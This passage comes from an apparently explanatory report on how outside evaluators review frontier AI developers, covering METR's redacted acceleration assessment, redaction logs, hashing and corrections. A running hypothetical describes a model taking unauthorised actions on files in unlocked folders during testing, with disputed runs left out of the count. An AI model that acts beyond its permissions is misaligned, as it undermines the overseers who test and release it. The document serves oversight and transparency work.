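- It chose its own sample from a complete list, and gives the size of both.
- It reports what it asked for and didn't get. A review that mentions no refusals may mean full access, or an evaluator who asked for little.
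- It says how many employees it interviewed, who selected them, and whether managers were present.
- It discloses who paid, what other business it has with the developer, and whether the developer could block the report or withdraw without notice.
- It found something. A first review with no criticism at all is more likely to be shallow than to describe a faultless company.
- Someone with the power to stop a release received the findings in time to use them.

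Few reports will show every sign, and a missing one is a reason to ask about it before dismissing the work. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case fixes its model, does the 1,000 new runs and decides to release it. The system card could say, "Independent experts reviewed our testing and supported our conclusion." That sentence might be true even if the experts only spent an afternoon reading the release memo.

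A more useful statement, also invented, would say that an outside evaluator obtained the list of all 1,004 runs the team had started. She read the four runs the team discarded after a server crash and 100 others she chose at random, and she spoke privately to three team members, including the one who had dissented in October. She found one scoring error, and correcting it raised the count of unauthorised actions from 2 to 3. The developer refused to show her the training data, so she could not tell whether the model had learned to respect unlocked folders in general or only the ones in the test.

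## Redacting, publishing and correcting the evidence

An evaluator with good access learns more than it can publish. On 5 November 2026, METR released its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and said at the start that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to report that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material.

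METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also examined test scores for unreleased models and internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. The full report it gave Anthropic was about 100 pages long.

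METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement comes from an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

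### What Anthropic removed

METR's report has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods, not more computing power), or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The simplified version below sets these gaps beside METR's public conclusions.

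| Question | What the public can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | About twice as fast; 1.9 times on the benchmark index, with an interval | Key intermediate measures; separate figures for each stage of training |
| What is causing it? | Perhaps 80% is due to AI; faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress; AI's share at each stage |
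| Will something slow it down? | METR saw no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months | Details of the bottlenecks it considered |
| What happens next? | Progress could speed up further | Forecasts for future models |

Readers can check part of the first answer, because the public version includes results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Readers depend much more on METR for the other questions. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed during the assessment, so the details evidently mattered, and an outside expert who saw them might have reached a different conclusion.

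One of the published figures is also hard to interpret without its background. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews. It is hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast, unless staff overestimate their own gains or the work they speed up isn't what limits progress.

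A table of redactions can't cover evidence that nobody gathered. METR disclosed that it had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

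In a defence of the redactions reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that giving rivals a roadmap would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons. METR also acknowledges that the redactions make the public rely on its judgment more than it considers ideal.

The roadmap argument works well for details of methods, because a paragraph explaining a new training technique that saves months of work could help every rival. The argument is weaker for a number such as the rate of progress at one stage of training, although rivals could still use it to decide where to look. Anthropic gave one general reason for all the redactions, so readers can't tell which passages described a technique and which contained figures that were merely awkward or commercially useful.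 As Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish also makes the company's final judgment about these risks, which is another reason to want someone else's opinion on each passage.

Anthropic does not appear to have published its own analysis by 4 December, though he had promised it "in the coming weeks". Its amended prospectus included a conclusion about the threshold for accelerated research, but little of the evidence behind it.

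### How much evidence should be public

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra says that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify cleanly, and that the science is too young for an outsider's verdict to settle such questions. Readers will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should be able to form their own view on the difficult scientific judgments.

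Her first reason is that more detailed evidence would help rival companies learn from one another. Researchers at AI developers already read other companies' system cards and risk reports to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring, partly because social and legal barriers make it hard to share details privately. But the published accounts are usually too general to copy. Open evidence would also allow scrutiny from scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but have less to gain from faster development. Finally, it would expose bad evaluators, since a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator if everyone could read how that evaluator had reached its conclusions.

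Cotra and McCandlish agree that competitors learn from what a company publishes, but differ mainly over what competitors would learn. A full description of how Anthropic catches misbehaving models could make another company's models safer, while a full description of how it trains them could speed up that company's work. This suggests that a developer should need a much better reason to withhold details about catching misbehavior than details about training. Some evidence, probably including a measure of how much AI contributes to training, would help competitors with both safety and speed.

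Cotra doesn't claim that evaluators can publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code the researchers used. METR also concedes that its acceleration report is less open than she recommends. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss more serious, because readers would benefit most from judging that kind of evidence for themselves.

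Even so, the published part supported a useful argument. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Anthropic made its own announcement four days later, on different grounds.

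Anthropic holds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In October, it wrote that it was instead giving evaluators deep access and having them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. The acceleration assessment took much the same approach, and it shows how easily the public can receive the conclusions without most of the evidence.

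METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) sets out its views on the information outsiders need to see the risks. A sensible answer has to differ by audience. In the acceleration case, a regulator could read the measures for each stage of training in confidence, and an independent panel of scientists could examine the bottlenecks under a non-disclosure agreement. The public would need the overall rate, its uncertainty, and an honest account of what only the regulator and the panel had seen. Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, but at present almost everyone outside the two organisations has to rely on one evaluator.

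### Control over what evaluators publish

Before the assessment appeared, the companies and their evaluators argued over who would control such reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

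The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have employees observe the embedded teams as they worked, but this could discourage other employees from speaking frankly. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. That seems reasonable for individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, it could worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators, and nobody would be able to compare companies from the inside.

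Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

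These answers describe limits on the companies' control, but a company's power to redact confidential information can be very broad if the company also decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are common in the technology industry and usually protect a product, but here the confidential information may be the evidence that the product is dangerous.

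A developer can also influence a report without removing anything from it. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that, when drafting and editing, they considered the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. A list of deleted passages would not show where wording had been softened, so an evaluator could keep the draft it sent to the company and let a trusted third party compare it with the final version.

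### Keeping a redaction log

A redaction log lists what was removed from a document and should give, for each item, the type of information, the reason for removing it, and the effect on the conclusion. American government agencies have had to do something similar since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), when a federal appeals court ruled that an agency withholding records from a freedom of information request must itemise them and match each to a legal exemption. Before that, requesters had to argue against exemptions without knowing what the agency was withholding.

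A redaction log can be very short. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed three redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers learn more from this list than from blacked-out text alone, but it would be more useful in the report itself than in a comment under a post about it.

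In the hypothetical case, suppose the developer later fixes the model, releases it, and describes the October test in its system card. It removes two paragraphs. An invented log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | System card, account of the October test, two paragraphs |
| Type of information | The steps that led the earlier version to change files in an unlocked folder, including its reasoning in run 142 |
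| Reason | Security: a user could recreate the situation to get a model past a restriction |
| Still public | 3 unauthorised actions in 200 runs, or 1 in 198 without the two disputed runs; the folder was unlocked in both |
| Effect on the conclusion | Large. The two runs put the model over its limit, and readers can't judge whether they should count without the transcripts. |
| Decision to redact | The security team asked for it and the executive responsible for releases approved it |
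| Who has read the full text | The board and the outside evaluator, who accepts the reason |
| Next review | When every version in use has the fix, or six months after release if that comes first |

The outside evaluator should fill in the field that states how a redaction affects the conclusion, because the developer has a reason to write "none". The evaluator should also be able to object in public without revealing the withheld information. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can do this at Anthropic.

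A log of deleted passages has a serious gap because it omits evidence that the developer never put in the document. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on. A log of redactions for that section could therefore have been blank, even though the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence. It is better to start by listing the evidence behind each conclusion and marking which items are public. METR's table in the acceleration report comes closer to this.

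### Summaries, restricted access and delay

Courts often have to decide a dispute fairly when some of the evidence is secret, and a developer could borrow several of their methods.

One option is to replace the secret with a summary. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a 1980 law for American criminal cases, prosecutors can ask to give the defence an unclassified summary instead of a classified document. The judge allows this only if the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make his defence. If the summary doesn't, and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charges that depend on the original.

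Anthropic's August risk report shows why the test is a good one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speedup below a factor of 2, while the private version said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence did reflect its best guess. But readers of that sentence could not tell how uncertain the company was, and disclosing the uncertainty would hardly have helped a competitor. Anyone writing a public summary should check that it conveys the same degree of confidence as the original.

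Courts can also show the original to a few people under a protective order. The order specifies who may read the material, what they may use it for, and how they must store and return it. A judge can punish anyone who breaks it. The New Jersey court chose this method for TrueAllele's source code. A developer can write similar terms into a contract, such as requiring readers to use company computers and make no copies. The developer can sue over a breach, but the reader has no judge to appeal to if the terms are unreasonable.

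In a private review, a judge reads the disputed document alone and decides whether the other side should have it. The closest equivalent for AI developers is probably METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. METR read the full text, then approved the redactions and confirmed that the public version marked them accurately. Unlike a judge, METR could only offer an opinion and could not order disclosure. A regulator, or a reviewer whom both sides appoint in advance and agree to obey, would be better able to refuse a redaction.

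Finally, a developer can publish the material later. Security researchers often keep the details of a software flaw private for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, while the manufacturer repairs it. The developer should set the publication date, or the event that will trigger publication, when it makes the redaction, because the right moment will rarely seem to have come later. Delay works well for a flaw that someone can fix or a commercial secret that will soon be out of date, but not for instructions that could help someone make a pathogen, which may be as dangerous in ten years. If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, holding evidence back for a year would cover about two years of progress at the old rate, and the public would get the evidence after the decisions it should have informed.

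### Fixing a document's content with a hash

A developer that delays releasing a document could rewrite it before anyone sees it. The developer can rule this out by first publishing a hash of the document, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to create a second file with the same hash.

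The procedure takes a few minutes:

1. Finish the document and add a long random string at the end.
2. Calculate the hash and publish it with the date, somewhere the developer can't later edit.
3. Keep the exact file, including the random string. Even saving it in another format would change the hash.
4. When the document is released, anyone can calculate the hash again and compare it with the published one.

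The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the file in the hypothetical case contained only the number of unauthorised actions in 200 runs, an outsider could hash every number from 0 to 200 and see which one matched.

A single hash for a whole document is little use if part of the document has to stay secret, because a reader needs the complete file to check the hash. The developer can instead hash each section or transcript separately. If the hypothetical developer had published a hash for each of the 200 transcripts on the day of the run, an evaluator who later received only 198 files would have found two hashes without a match and known, before reading any of the files, that something was missing.

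A hash can show that a document hasn't changed since the hash appeared, but not that the document is true. It also won't reveal runs that the developer never hashed. A dishonest company could publish hashes of two contradictory reports and later release whichever suited it, so each hash needs a public label identifying the file.

### What companies disclose in practice

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the longest-running attempt to measure how transparent AI developers are. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and gave 13 of them a score out of 100. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports about their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team collected the information itself, using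 AI agents to help with the search and people to check what the agents found. Companies could respond and clarify.

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

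The fall of 17 points overstates how much companies changed. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The 2024 average was also higher because, under a procedure introduced that year, companies published new information in reports they prepared for the index. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports again scored considerably higher. Mistral, which lost 37 points, was one of six companies whose information the team had to collect itself. But some of the decline is real. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also scored 2 to 29 points lower than in 2024, and several companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

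Developers published more about their tests than about their training data or computing power, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat a test. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. The scores also predate most of the state laws and the European enforcement powers, so the next edition will better show whether those rules have made a difference. A high total would not guarantee good safety evidence, because a company can earn points for reporting its energy use without disclosing which runs it excluded from a safety test.

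### Correcting a published result

Even a fully open result can be wrong. In March 2026, METR fixed a problem in how it calculated time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The change cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours in February to about 12.

METR published the explanation in a post called *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The title is accurate, but someone who had used the old numbers could easily not realise from it that the post affected them. A correction should be as visible as the original result. It should give the old and new values, explain the error and name the conclusions that change. The old version should stay available, with a note at the top, because people need to see what earlier decisions relied on. The organisation should also write directly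 to anyone it knows used the figure.

A developer that relied on the old figures first has to find the decisions that used them. This is easy if each decision entry names the source, its version and the date, but very hard if the entry says only that "METR's results were reassuring". The executive should then recheck the argument with the new figures. If the conclusion holds, a dated note is enough. If it doesn't, she needs to make a new decision and leave the original in the file unchanged.

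How a developer should respond to a correction depends on the direction of the error. The March fix made models look less capable, so it gave no reason to reconsider a release that the developer had justified by a model's modest abilities. A developer that had restricted a model because of a high time horizon might want to review the restriction, but it shouldn't lift it automatically, since the model's actual abilities hadn't changed. Forecasts need checking too, because if the fix lowered the figures for older models less than those for recent ones, the trend is a little flatter than it looked.

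A 20% change is small compared with the uncertainty in some of these estimates. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ran from 5 to 40 hours. An argument for release that holds at 12 hours but not at 14.5 was probably too fragile to rely on.

Corrections can be harder to handle when the limit is exact. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case released its fixed model after 3 unauthorised actions in 1,000 new runs, the most that its decision entry allowed. A month later, an employee rereads the transcripts and finds a fourth. The model no longer meets the condition for release, although the observed rate of 0.4% is still well below the limit of 1%. The upper end of the exact 95% interval rises from about 0.9% to just over 1%.

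If the developer corrects the system card but leaves the decision alone because the difference is so small, it will be releasing the model under a rule it changed after seeing the result. The executive could reasonably keep the model available while the team does more runs, but she should write that down as a new decision, with her reasons and a deadline for the new runs. She should also tell the outside evaluator, whose published statement still gives the count as 3.
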